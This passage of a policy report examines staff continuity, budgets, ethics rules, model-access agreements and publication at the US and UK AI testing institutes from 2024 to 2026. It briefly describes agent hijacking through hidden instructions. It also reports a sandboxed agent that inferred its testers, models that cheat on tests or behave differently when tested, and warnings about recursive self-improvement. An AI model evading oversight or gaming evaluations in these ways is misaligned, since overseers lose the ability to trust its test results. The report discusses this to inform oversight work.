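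American politicians have attacked lent staff as well as former company employees. In 2024 Senator Ted Cruz wrote to federal agencies about AI fellows paid by outside organizations, and the Senate Commerce Committee published a letter with questions for the commerce secretary about her department's staffing. Cruz argued that large AI companies were influencing policy from the inside. In Buchanan's case the supposed link was indirect, through a foundation that financed his research center at Georgetown and whose main donor had invested in Anthropic. Buchanan replied that he had followed every ethics rule and answered only to the president and senior White House staff. The Washington Examiner itself noted that such ties do not show that donors dictated anyone's views.

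Democratic congressman Ro Khanna (2026) wrote to Lutnick in August 2026 that many people attributed Burns's removal to the administration's hostility toward Anthropic. The hostility was not consistent across the government. Mitchell mentioned a report that the National Security Agency was using Anthropic's Mythos model at the time. An official who used to work for a company can become a liability when that company quarrels with the government, even if the government keeps buying its products.

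### The rules on conflicts

The formal American rules are fairly strict. Technical staff at the center must file a financial disclosure form within 30 days of starting and again every year. A criminal statute bars federal employees from working on matters in which they have a financial interest, unless they have a waiver or an exemption applies. A researcher with shares in Anthropic would normally have to sell them or avoid working on its models. Both requirements also apply to people on loan under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act.

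Under ethics regulations, for a year after leaving a private employer, staff should also not work on a specific matter involving that employer if a reasonable person would doubt their impartiality, unless the agency authorizes it. Strict application would keep a former OpenAI researcher from testing OpenAI's models in the year when their knowledge is freshest, but if the agency applied the rule loosely, the public would have to rely on its judgment. Former government staff may join an AI company but may not represent it to the government on specific matters they handled in government.

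British civil servants must declare shares and business interests that their official work could affect. They may also need approval for some outside jobs for up to two years after they leave. Outsiders can more easily check the interests of ministers' appointees, because DSIT publishes a register in which Hogarth declares his own interests and those of his close family. The register describes his wife's investments only as companies that the department considered outside the institute's work.

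The weakness in both countries is that the public can learn the least about the people closest to the tests. American disclosure forms are confidential, and the British registers do not cover ordinary research staff. A supervisor may know that an evaluator owns shares in a company and has stopped working on its models, but readers of the published evaluation have no way to know.

### How many staff would remain after an election

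Neither institute publishes its exit rate. The best substitute is contract length, which serves as a rough estimate of average tenure in the retention formula. A two-year stay then implies an exit rate of 50 percent. The last row applies the same calculation to the roughly ten years that heads of the Fed's forecasting division served.

| Assumed average stay | Exit rate | Left after 4 years (a presidential term) | Left after 5 years (the longest UK parliament) |
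|---|---|---|---|
| 18 months (midpoint of the 2024 UK notice) | 67% | 1% | 0.4% |
| 2 years (maximum in the 2024 UK notice) | 50% | 6% | 3% |
| 4 years (US maximum without a new competition) | 25% | 32% | 24% |
| 10 years (heads of Fed forecasting) | 10% | 66% | 59% |

If the UK institute's 100 or so technical staff stayed two years on average, only about six would remain after a four-year presidential term and three after a full five-year parliament. These figures are probably too low, because some staff are permanent and others renew. If everyone served out a two-year contract and then chose whether to renew, the share left after four years and two rounds of renewal would be 25 percent if half renewed each time and 64 percent if four-fifths did. Persuading people to renew can therefore do more for continuity than lengthening the first contract by a few months.

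The American estimate has the opposite problem, because four years is the most a recruit can serve before a new competition, and some will leave earlier or fail the trial period. A scientist who joined in spring 2026 could stay until spring 2030, more than a year after the next president takes office in January 2029, but one who joined in early 2025 would have to leave or compete again around the time of that inauguration.

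Publicly visible departures are consistent with short stays among senior staff. A late November 2026 copy of the AI Security Institute's *Careers* page still includes recruiting quotations from Irving and Yarin Gal, an Oxford professor, under the titles "Former Chief Scientist" and "Former Research Director". But other staff may stay longer, because senior researchers have the best outside offers.

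New hires can replace staff who leave, but hiring had slowed by autumn 2026. The same page listed no open technical roles, and NIST's *Careers at CAISSI*, updated on September 30, showed that none of the center's six teams was hiring. Either may be a short pause between recruitment rounds. If a pause lasted, an institute with a two-year average stay would lose half its staff in the first year, with no new hires arriving in time to learn from them.

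### What remains when the staff leave

Software can preserve some of what staff know after they leave. The UK institute built and released Inspect, an open-source program for testing AI models that anyone can use and change. Each test has a set of tasks, a procedure for the model to attempt them, and a scorer that marks the results. Inspect can run the same test on different companies' models, and it logs what each model did. If everyone who wrote a test of hacking ability had left, a new engineer could still run it on next year's model and compare the score with earlier ones.

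Inspect also depends less on its makers because people outside the institute know it. The institute's 2026 advertisement lists it among the tools a good applicant may already have used. The US center's staff adapted AgentDojo, an academic test of whether attackers can hijack AI agents, to run on Inspect and published the code. If the UK government closed the institute, other researchers could maintain the software.

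The tests become outdated faster than the program does. In spring 2026 the institute found that models from Anthropic and OpenAI could complete a 32-step attack on a corporate network much faster than a skilled human, who would need about 20 hours. Once every new model finishes such an attack, the test no longer shows which model is more dangerous, and someone has to design a harder one. Written attack methods become outdated even sooner, because the institute reports weaknesses to the companies, which then try to fix them.

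Old tests can also mislead an inexperienced tester. A model may score badly because the tester gave it poor tools or too few attempts, and a company could release it because of the low score. A model may also score well by cheating, for example by finding the answers in a file. The US center has covered this problem on its NIST-hosted research blog. Inspect's logs make cheating easier to find, but somebody has to read them and recognize it.

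Written test protocols help with some of this. A protocol sets out in advance how many attempts a model gets, which tools it may use and what counts as success. New staff can repeat a test without asking the people who designed it, and a minister who dislikes the result will find it harder to claim that the test was unfair. The protocol cannot cover a danger that its designers did not foresee, and without a legal duty to follow it, a new director can replace it. Protocols help new staff continue routine testing but are much less useful for deciding what to test next.

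Signed agreements can outlast everyone who negotiated them, because the parties are the government body and the company. At the US center, a partnerships team manages these agreements, and a newcomer to that team can ask for access to a model in their first week. But either side can reopen the agreements, as the center already has. A general agreement may also leave open important details, such as how many days testers get before release and whether they receive a version with its safeguards removed. An experienced official knows what the company provided last time and whom to call when it offers less, while a successor with only the signed text may accept three days of access without knowing that the previous team had two weeks.

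## The United States in 2025 and 2026: who left and which commitments survived

Who stayed at the US center after Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025 determined whether it still had officials who remembered what each company used to provide. On Trump's first day back, the Office of Personnel Management, which sets staffing policy for federal agencies, sent a memo suggesting that agencies consider firing probationary employees. Agencies can dismiss these employees much more easily than others. Most are new to federal jobs, though some are long-serving staff who were recently transferred or promoted.

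The US AI Safety Institute, as the center was then called, had done nearly all its hiring in 2024. According to Hyperdimensional's *On the US AI Safety Institute*, virtually all its staff were therefore on probation. (Dean Ball, who wrote the essay, later worked on AI policy in Trump's White House.) An older organization is less exposed because, if it replaces a quarter of its staff each year, only about a quarter are in their first year at any time.

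### Layoffs that mostly missed the institute

On February 19, 2025, two weeks after Elizabeth Kelly left as director of the AI Safety Institute, Axios' *NIST prepares to cut AI Safety Institute, CHIPS staff* (2025) reported that NIST was preparing to cut 497 people. Fortune (2025) reported that NIST had roughly 3,400 employees, so the cut would have been about 15 percent. Axios described the AI Safety Institute as "gutted", and Fortune described it as effectively finished.

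On March 3, NIST dismissed 73 probationary employees, about one in seven of the number it had reportedly planned to dismiss. Axios (2025) reported that 42 of them worked in the offices that run the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law subsidizing semiconductor production, and that none of the 73 were technical staff. The institute therefore apparently lost no evaluators this way. Nobody seems to have published a breakdown of the other 31, who may have included a few of the institute's administrative staff.

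It is not clear why the institute escaped. The Office of Personnel Management had revised its memo to say it was not ordering anyone to fire probationary staff, and a federal court in California had ruled that the office had no authority to give such orders. But NIST went ahead with its dismissals after the ruling, according to Nextgov/FCW's *NIST fires over 70 probationary employees* (2025), so neither can be the whole explanation. Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) reported that May that the institute had narrowly avoided major cuts by the Department of Government Efficiency, Elon Musk's cost-cutting team. NIST may have decided to protect people who would be hard to replace.

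An institute can lose staff even if threatened layoffs never happen, because AI researchers who read that they are about to lose their jobs can quickly find others. ABC News reports that the center "has experienced departures" but gives no number.

### Who stayed

The leadership team of April 2024 is the best public baseline. FedScoop's *Commerce adds five members to AI Safety Institute leadership* lists seven people. Three had jobs close to the technical work: Kelly, chief technology officer Elham Tabassi and head of AI safety Paul Christiano. The other four handled administration, long-term vision, advice and international relations. Kelly left in February 2025, and Tabassi moved to the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. Christiano was still head of AI safety in July 2026, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. He had stayed through the 14 months without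 a permanent director and through Collin Burns's few days as director.

Two people familiar with the center told Transformer that it was testing frontier models and doing research as before. The article calls the center's technical staff some of the strongest in Washington. This suggests that the core of the team survived the change of government, but one senior scientist and two anonymous sources are thin evidence.

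The center does not seem to publish its headcount, so the change since January 2025 can't be measured. Transformer reported that the UK institute had more than three times as many staff. If that refers to the UK's 100 or so technical staff, the American center has about 30. The budget gives a rough upper limit. The middle of the center's advertised pay range is about $160,000, and benefits might add a third, for a total of about $213,000 a person. At that rate, a $10 million budget would pay for 47 people, with nothing left for computing.

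Other parts of NIST lost more people. Cybersecurity Dive reported that senior cybersecurity staff and roughly ten of their colleagues left the agency in a round of departures in 2025, and a former official called the losses "massive". The center works alongside these teams, so it probably lost some useful colleagues even where it kept its own staff.

### Existence and budget

The center has kept its role and its appropriation. It received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. With inflation at 3 percent a year, a flat budget loses about 6 percent of its value in two years, so the center narrowly fails the budget test.

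It passes if one counts a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, which helps federal agencies pay for new technology. Transformer reported the loan, which is spread over two years and raised the center's funding for 2026 to about $15 million. The loan probably explains why Transformer put the UK institute's funding at almost six times the center's, while ABC News put it at eight times. When the loan runs out, the center's funding will return to $10 million unless Congress adds more.

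In June 2026 the House science committee unanimously approved H.R. 9363, a bill that would write the center into law for the first time and authorize $20 million a year for it. The bill's sponsor, Republican Jay Obernolte, thinks the center needs about $100 million. According to FedScoop, he proposed that figure as an amendment but withdrew it because nobody could yet say exactly how much the center would need. Transformer reports that he withdrew it because a House rule then capped authorizations in such bills at $20 million. The bill would only authorize the spending, and Congress would have to vote the money separately.

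The staff who stayed cannot have done much to protect the budget. It survived partly because Congress funded the government for fiscal 2025 largely by extending the previous year's spending levels. More importantly, the administration found a use for the center. In an early 2025 essay, Ball argued that the government needs to know whether AI systems could help someone cause a catastrophe, and that closing the institute would only mean building it again elsewhere. Three months later Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, kept the organization and gave it a mission that suited Trump's priorities, including tests of Chinese models.

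### Agreements with the companies

Before Kelly left, the institute had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that let it test their models before release. CNA's *US AI Safety Institute director leaves role* reported in February 2025 that the administration's plans for the institute were unclear. The center renegotiated the agreements but kept them, and in May 2026 it announced new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

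The center soon took down the announcement because White House officials told it to do so while they finished an executive order on AI security, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal report from June 2026. The removal does not seem to have ended the agreements. After Chris Fall resigned as director in July, Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* still named all five companies as working with the center, though the article may have relied on older information.

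The events of June are better evidence of access. Lutnick imposed export controls on Anthropic, and the company took its Mythos and Fable models offline. Transformer reported that the center seems to have tested the model days earlier. Anthropic was by then in open conflict with the administration, so it must have seen some benefit in cooperating. The benefit may have been that some officials understood its models and could explain them to others in the government.

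In June 2026 OpenAI also asked the government to give the center more resources and responsibilities, and it had discussed the center's importance with administration officials. It had reason to prefer testing by the center, a civilian laboratory with no power to block a release, to testing by a security agency that might recommend delay. Trump's order of June 2, 2026, as Budd (2026) summarizes it in a letter to the White House, told the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to develop a classified process for measuring models' hacking ability. CyberScoop's *Trump postpones executive order focused on AI security* reports that an earlier draft would have given the government 90 days to study a model before release.

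The companies' interest therefore best explains why testing continued. Staff who stayed made it easier because the companies already knew them, but the companies would presumably have ended access if they had seen no advantage in it. Their support could weaken, since Anthropic and OpenAI have also promoted private evaluation firms, whose access they can limit. Logan Koepke, of the civil rights nonprofit Upturn, told the Associated Press that this leaves the role of government testing unclear.

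The usefulness of the access is also hard to judge. OpenAI's model card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable credit the UK institute with finding several vulnerabilities but do not credit the American center with any. The center may have reported its findings privately or concentrated on dangerous abilities rather than weaknesses in safeguards. Outsiders cannot check, partly because the terms of testing are now less visible. The White House completed a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 but had not released it by September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

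### A narrower list of risks

Lutnick's June 2025 statement narrowed the center's stated purpose to national security and competition with other countries. Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand* called this a sharp ideological break with the institute's past. Oduro (2025) objected in *Shaping AI Standards to Protect America's Most Vulnerable* that the institute had been meant to work with universities and civil society groups, whereas the center would be industry's "primary point of contact".

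But Oduro, a policy manager at the research institute Data & Society, describes a narrowing that began under Biden. At a NIST workshop in November 2023, organizers proposed a working group on society and technology. She asked them to make civil society's concerns, such as discrimination by AI systems, part of every group's work. NIST did not, and it turned the proposed group into one on safety and security.

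Ball, who disliked the Biden administration's broad idea of AI safety, reached a similar conclusion. He wrote that most of the institute's staff cared about catastrophic risks, and that it had published no document he would call "woke". He thought that NIST, not the institute, was the part of government preoccupied with bias and misinformation. Since two critics with opposite politics agree that the institute did little on discrimination, Lutnick's statement probably ended few existing projects on it, but made the center much less likely to start any.

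The staff's existing technical work continued. In January 2025 the institute published research on agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as an email, to take control of the agent. The center was still testing models for this weakness in July 2026. The political mandate and the staff's interests coincided here, so the case is little evidence of whether the staff could have kept a line of work that political leaders disliked.

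The administration later dropped a risk it had added itself. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, it told the center to study whether Chinese models repeat Communist Party talking points and censor their answers, and to publish the results where appropriate. Press reports said the center's latest evaluations no longer included findings on this, and in August 2026 Khanna asked Lutnick why. The center's mission page on the NIST site still lists "malign foreign influence" among its subjects. Because no scientist at the center has given a technical reason for the omission, the commitment has partly failed.

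In both cases the White House and the commerce secretary decided the outcome. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, told the Associated Press that the focus on national security pushes aside the dangers AI poses to consumers, privacy and civil rights. Also, when the center drops a subject without explanation, outsiders cannot tell whether it found nothing or stopped looking.

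### The halt in publication

The table lists the center's known public evaluations of particular models.

| Date | Model | Developer |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded version), with the UK institute | Anthropic, US |
| December 2024 | o1, with the UK institute | OpenAI, US |
| September 2025 | Several DeepSeek models | DeepSeek, China |
| November 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot AI, China |
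| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek, China |
| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Z.ai, China |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3, with the UK institute | Moonshot AI, China |

The center seems to have published no separate evaluation of an American model since Trump took office. This is not quite certain, because the list of publications on NIST's website leaves out the Kimi K2 evaluation and may leave out others. Some of the reports on Chinese models also give scores for American ones, but only for comparison. The center's public findings had thus come to focus on foreign competitors about eight months before anyone reported an order to stop. The American companies may have preferred this, since it let them decide what to say about tests of their own models.

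On June 9, 2026, The Wall Street Journal, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, had told the center to stop publishing its assessments while the government implemented Trump's order of June 2. The center would continue testing internally. White House spokeswoman Liz Huston neither confirmed nor denied the report, saying that the whole administration was working closely together.

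No written instruction has become public, so the claim rests mostly on the Journal's anonymous sources. On June 26, Republican senator Ted Budd wrote to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, asking them to let the center publish. His letter shows that he took the report seriously, but it cites the Journal's article, so it is not independent confirmation. The Associated Press report carried by ABC News in November is more useful because it describes the center as having stopped publishing and adds that Congress began asking in August why it had stopped.

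Two evaluations nevertheless appeared in July. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), a 21-page report dated July 8, came out on July 17. That month the center and its British counterpart, UK AISI, also published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). According to Khanna, the two institutes found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks. The White House may have allowed reports on Chinese models, or officials may have relaxed the order for a few weeks. A late November copy of the center's webpage still showed the GLM-5.2 report as news, which is consistent with a near-complete halt after July.

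A reasonable argument for secrecy is that a detailed report on how well a new model breaks into computer systems could show criminals which model to use. Under the June order, the NSA's director decides when the government may share results from the classified tests. Budd supported a role for the NSA but argued that open findings help American researchers, and that the center had warned businesses off unsafe products by reporting DeepSeek's security flaws. His argument is strongest for models that anyone can already download, because a criminal can test those without the government's help, and weaker for unreleased American models.

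The White House stopped publication by changing its mind about what outsiders should see, and it did not need to dismiss any evaluators to do so. According to the Journal, the center kept testing models and working with other agencies, so the staff who could have written the reports were still there. Scientists at a public body have no right to publish against orders, and the companies whose support helped preserve the testing agreements had little reason to insist on public reports about themselves.

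### Reporting to the White House

According to CNA, the October 2026 plan for three of the center's senior people to report to Kratsios and Cairncross also involved moving them to the White House. A White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with the Commerce Department and wanted the center's leaders closer to decisions on AI. CNA did not name the three officials.

On November 8 the Associated Press (AP) reported that officials at the center had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Its sources were two former officials who asked for anonymity to protect people still at the center. This could be the October plan in practice, or a compromise after the formal move had stalled. The White House did not answer the AP's specific questions about the center, and Cairncross lost his job on November 19, so it is unclear who would now supervise the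 three.

Critics fear that the White House could soften or suppress findings that the technology industry would dislike. Informal reporting makes this harder to detect, because someone other than an official's formal superior can read the drafts without any change to the organization chart. If a formal order moves the official to another office, Congress can ask to see the order and question the new superior.

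The more hopeful reading is that a center close to the president would have more influence and perhaps more money, since it had little of either in the Commerce Department. When the administration acted against Anthropic in June, Chris Fall, then the center's director, received a briefing on the model, but Transformer found that the center's evaluations had little effect on the decision. The people with influence included Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles and David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser. Kratsios also told Congress in July that the center "can certainly benefit from more resources".

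The White House may also have needed the center's people. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* reported in June that Sriram Krishnan, a senior AI adviser, and Thomas Lind, Cairncross's head of policy, were about to leave, further reducing the White House's technical expertise. Moving three experienced evaluators to the White House could improve its decisions. On this view, keeping skilled staff at the center gave the government a reason to preserve their work but also to want closer control over it.

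Both readings could be correct, because an adviser can gain influence over decisions while losing the freedom to publish disagreement. So far there is more evidence that the center has lost that freedom than that it has gained influence. One of the two proposed supervisors had reportedly ordered the halt in publication, whereas ABC News still put the center's budget at $10 million in November. The White House had also removed both Burns and the announcement of the new agreements without giving a public reason.

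There is no public evidence that anyone has rewritten a finding, and the GLM-5.2 report is mild evidence that no one has. In it, the center judged that this Chinese model was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release in June 2026, and that its hacking ability was similar to that of an American model released in February. An administration eager to advertise America's lead might have preferred a gap longer than four months. But the report concerned a foreign company, and interference is most likely when a finding would embarrass an American one. No such report has appeared, so that case remains untested.

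### What it costs to rebuild

The center avoided mass dismissals, so it is unclear how quickly it could have recovered from them. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps protect government networks and essential services from hackers, gives some idea. Roughly 1,000 people, nearly a third of its workforce, left in the first months of Trump's second term. About 600 of them took a buyout, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Is Rebuilding US Cyber Defences After More Than 1,000 Staff Left*. Nearly all its senior officials had left by mid-2025. The White House's proposed fiscal 2026 budget would have cut its positions from 3,732 to 2,649.

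A year later the administration was trying to reverse the losses. In June 2026 Markwayne Mullin, the homeland security secretary, said that the agency probably needed about 600 more people and that hiring them could take a year. In November the White House announced that the agency had waived hiring limits, had added more than 200 people to its most important roles and expected more than 400 others in the coming months. Even if all the expected recruits arrive, the new staff will replace about three-fifths of the 1,000 who left, and many will have to learn what their predecessors knew.

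Besides money, background checks held up hiring. DiMolfetta (2026), in *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says*, reported in September that about 250 recruits could not start until the government finished their checks. Representative James Walkinshaw, a Democrat, warned that people would hesitate to join an agency that officials had publicly criticized and whose staff they had pushed to leave. In the meantime, the agency had ended some of its work, including funding for outside election security programs. The Record's *Lawmakers call for investigation into impact of CISA staffing cuts* describes a request by Democratic members of Congress that government auditors examine how the cuts had affected the agency's ability to function.

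The comparison has limits because the cybersecurity agency had over 3,000 employees doing many kinds of work, while the center probably has a few dozen people in one specialty. Losing a third of them might mean only ten resignations. That is a small number to replace, but the ten could include everyone who knows how to test whether a model helps people make biological weapons. AI companies would be bidding for the same recruits, and those who need access to classified tests would also have to wait for clearance.

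Congress established the agency by statute in 2018, which it has not done for the center. The law kept the agency in existence, but it still lost a third of its staff within months. H.R. 9363 would give the center similar legal standing, which would make it harder to abolish but would not by itself stop a president from offering its scientists a buyout.

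## The United Kingdom under three prime ministers: what the institute kept and what it changed

No British government has tried to shrink the UK institute. Rishi Sunak, a Conservative, opened it in November 2023. He lost the general election of July 4, 2024, and Labour's Keir Starmer took office the next day. Starmer resigned in the summer of 2026, and Andy Burnham, also Labour, replaced him on July 20, according to The Straits Times' *Burnham picks Narayan as first British AI minister to attend Cabinet*. The minister responsible for the institute also changed in September 2025.

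| From | Prime minister | Minister responsible | What the government did to the institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Sunak | Michelle Donelan | Founded it |
| July 2024 | Starmer | Peter Kyle | Renamed it and narrowed its scope |
| September 2025 | Starmer | Liz Kendall | No major change |
| July 2026 | Burnham | Kanishka Narayan | Moved it to the Cabinet Office and promised more money |

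### Burnham's first day

On the day he took office, Burnham abolished DSIT, the technology department that housed the institute. Jones (2026) reported that evening, in *Reynolds returns to a beefed-up business brief as Burnham axes DSIT*, that most of its work went to an enlarged business department under Jonathan Reynolds. According to Raconteur's *Does Burnham’s AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?*, the institute moved instead to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister. Verdict's *The fall of DSIT* reports that Burnham created the AI Taskforce, Ilott's new post, at the same time.

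Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, publicly criticized the upheaval, warning that civil servants leave when governments reorganize departments at random. Matt Clifford, a former government adviser on AI, called the decision "a big mistake". Raconteur cites an estimate by the Institute for Government, a think tank, that each new department costs at least £15 million up front and far more in lost productivity. Downing Street replied that the merger would tie technology more closely to economic growth.

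The change was milder for the institute than it looked. Narayan had been the junior minister for AI since September 2025, so he already knew the subject, and Burnham promoted him to attend cabinet. On November 30, four months after the department ceased to exist, the footer of the institute's website still listed the institute as part of it. Hogarth's warning is hard to check because the institute publishes no exit rate, and a researcher unhappy in July might not leave until the following year.

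### Funding from Sunak to Burnham

The taskforce that became the institute started with £100 million in 2023. When the institute launched, Sunak's government promised to repeat the taskforce's 2024–25 funding every year for the rest of the decade, if the institute could show that it still needed the money. That promise did not bind Starmer's Labour government, which in August 2024 shelved £1.3 billion of computing projects that the Conservatives had announced, including a supercomputer in Edinburgh, but kept funding the institute.

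By spring 2026 the institute had £360 million of government money behind it, according to the New York Times article in The Indian Express. The article gives no yearly figures, but the one-eighth ratio between the American and British budgets, which the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) repeats, allows an estimate:

$10 million × 8 = $80 million, or about £60 million a year

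At that rate, £360 million would last six years. The institute and its taskforce were then about three years old, so the total must include money for future years.

On October 24, 2026, the government promised the institute an additional £120 million, about two years of its estimated budget, The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reported. The article doesn't give a period for the funding, but the money would raise the annual budget by two-thirds if spread over three years, or by 40 percent over five. Two days before the promise, according to the article, governments and companies had shut down websites around the world because AI models had found critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use. The shutdowns probably did more to bring the money than anything the institute's staff had said.

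The same package included £100 million for a separate AI Biosecurity Lab to detect and track biological threats. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* later reported a total of £500 million for testing frontier AI, for AI-powered cyber defenses, and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils. If the institute's £120 million is part of that total, it makes up 24 percent.

The institute has probably passed the budget test for the 2024 handover, since it still had its role and a growing budget after the full financial year from April 2025 to March 2026. The test can't be applied to Burnham until March 2028, when the first full financial year since his arrival ends.

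### Access to unreleased models

The institute's access to companies' models seems to have widened after the 2024 handover. At Bletchley Park in 2023, leading companies agreed that governments could test their models before release, but Politico reported in April 2024 that most had not yet let the institute do so. Under Starmer, the institute and its American counterpart jointly tested an Anthropic model and an OpenAI model by the end of 2024. Whittaker's *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security* notes that on October 6, 2025 both companies reported voluntary work with the two institutes on their safeguards, and that the British side had described "deep system access" from developers. The institute's early access to Anthropic's Mythos in April 2026 fits the same trend.

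There is less evidence for Burnham's first months. The institute's directors used data from OpenAI and Anthropic in a letter to him that November, but Anthropic had already published its main figure in September. The October funding report still describes the institute as testing the most powerful models before their release.

British politics may matter less to this commitment than American politics. OpenAI and Anthropic are American companies, and Google owns London-based Google DeepMind. Bloomberg's account of Burnham's appointments, carried by The Straits Times, mentions Washington's willingness to cut off foreign access to advanced models. A British institute with excellent staff and a supportive prime minister could still lose its access because of a White House order.

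### From "safety" to "security"

On February 14, 2025, seven months after Labour took office, Kyle announced at the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. The renamed institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. A new team would work with the Home Office, the interior ministry, on crimes such as fraud and making child abuse images. Three days earlier, the United Kingdom and the United States had declined to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit, so many observers took the new name as a gesture toward Trump's administration. Kyle said the institute's work would not change.

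| Research topic | Before February 2025 | After |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons | Studied | Studied |
| Loss of human control over AI | Studied | Studied |
| Influence on people's opinions and behavior | Studied | Studied, including a 2025 study of political persuasion |
| Bias and discrimination | A small part of the work | No longer a focus |
| Fraud and other crime | No separate team | New team |

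Kyle defended the second row of this table in a letter that he placed in the libraries of both Houses of Parliament. He cited the International AI Safety Report, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and wrote that risks might come from malicious users and "from the models themselves". The institute has since studied whether models recognize a test and change their behavior during it, which would make a dangerous model look safe. In July 2025 it opened a grant program for research on keeping AI systems under human control. The institute therefore continued, under its new name, the work that most AI safety researchers associated with the old one.

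The institute had never done much work on bias, though in February 2024 it published examples of racial bias in image generators. Its scientists gave no technical reason for dropping the subject, so the commitment on the range of risks failed in part, and the new crime team does not make up for that. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, publicly objected at the time that the government had cut bias from the institute's scope.

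The institute's staff did not object in public, and Hogarth endorsed the change, saying that security had been the focus from the start. It is hard to infer much from the staff's silence, because civil service rules forbid them to criticize government policy in public. Perhaps most of them agreed with Kyle. The subject was dropped even though Hogarth, Leung, Irving and the director were all in post.

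### What the institute publishes

The institute has published steadily under Labour. In April 2026, for example, AI Security Institute staff described putting an open-source AI agent called OpenClaw into a sandbox, a sealed-off part of a computer system. Despite the precautions, the agent worked out which organization was testing it, inferred who one of the human operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of the research. The staff published this result even though it is awkward for the institute, whose tests depend on models not learning too much about them.

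The New York Times reported that the institute also keeps much of its research private and shares it only with certain agencies and companies. Some of this secrecy is easy to defend. A reporter watched four of the institute's experts get a chatbot to produce a recipe for anthrax, and the newspaper agreed not to name the chatbot. But the institute does not publish a list of the tests it has run, so outsiders cannot calculate what share of its findings it publishes.

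The institute has reported serious gaps in the safeguards of every leading model it has tested, including Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. British ministers probably found this easier to accept than American ones would have, because most of the companies are foreign. Google DeepMind is the closest Britain has to a national champion in AI, so a severe finding about one of its models would put more pressure on the institute not to publish.

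### The senior people who stayed, and what they preserved

Neither Irving nor Leung still held a full-time job at the institute by late November 2026.

| Person | Under Sunak | Under Starmer | Under Burnham |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ian Hogarth | Chair | Chair | Chair when Burnham took office |
| Jade Leung | Helped to set up the institute | Chief technology officer, and the prime minister's AI adviser from August 2025 | Same posts until the end of September 2026, then vice-chair |
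| Geoffrey Irving | Chief scientist from April 2024 | Chief scientist | Had left by late November 2026 |
| Henry de Zoete | The prime minister's AI adviser | Outside the institute's leadership | One of two directors by November 2026 |

Hogarth is the best example of continuity, but he is not a member of the technical staff, and ministers chose him and could replace him. Leung served under all three prime ministers and left her full-time posts about ten weeks after Burnham arrived, though no public evidence connects her decision to the reorganization. The Cabinet Office credited her with building the institute's research capability and securing an AI agreement between Britain and Ukraine, but neither achievement shows that she preserved a commitment that a new minister wanted to end.

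Irving's case has the same difficulty. He joined under Sunak and was still there when Kyle changed the institute's scope. The research on loss of control continued, as he would have wanted, but Kyle wanted it too. By November 2026 Irving had left and the directors were giving that risk more prominence than ever. This suggests the research no longer depended on him, though he may have trained the people who continued it. Showing that senior staff preserved something would require a record of a minister proposing to drop it and the staff changing the minister's mind. No such record seems to be public.

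### The directors' letter of November 2026

de Zoete and Burnikell, the two directors, wrote a four-page letter to Burnham dated November 29, and the prime minister's office published it the next afternoon. The letter was about AI companies' growing use of AI to build their next models. This could lead to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their successors without human involvement. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, the directors wrote that this prospect had "come a lot closer in recent months", and that there was no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

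Inc. Russia, a business magazine, summarized the figures behind the warning. In August 2026 Anthropic's Claude did most of the work, under human supervision, on 26 percent of the company's research tasks, up from less than 1 percent in February. At OpenAI, the average researcher directed AI agents that did the equivalent of almost six eight-hour days of work every day, up from about half a day at the start of the year. At list prices, the agents cost about twice the researchers' pay, excluding shares.

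The argument holds even without full automation. If AI systems write more code and run more experiments than people can check, companies will have to use other AI systems to check the work, and the errors those systems miss can affect the next generation. Companies also use their strongest models internally for months before release and may never release some of them, so governments could learn about a dangerous ability late. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, published the same day, adds that faster progress could outpace the ability to measure what models can do, assess the risks and test safeguards. It also notes that people still set the research priorities.

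The institute's cyber tests had shown a similar acceleration. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* reports that the length of cyber task AI could complete on its own had been doubling every eight months, and that by February 2026 the doubling time had fallen to under five months. Over a year, doubling every eight months multiplies the length by about 2.8, compared with about 5.3 for doubling every five months.

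The directors' proposal was more modest. The institute would publish draft voluntary standards within weeks, covering the monitoring of advanced models, openness about automated research, and risk management. Each developer now decides for itself how much danger is acceptable, and outsiders often cannot check whether it stays within its own limit.

### Whether the letter shows independence

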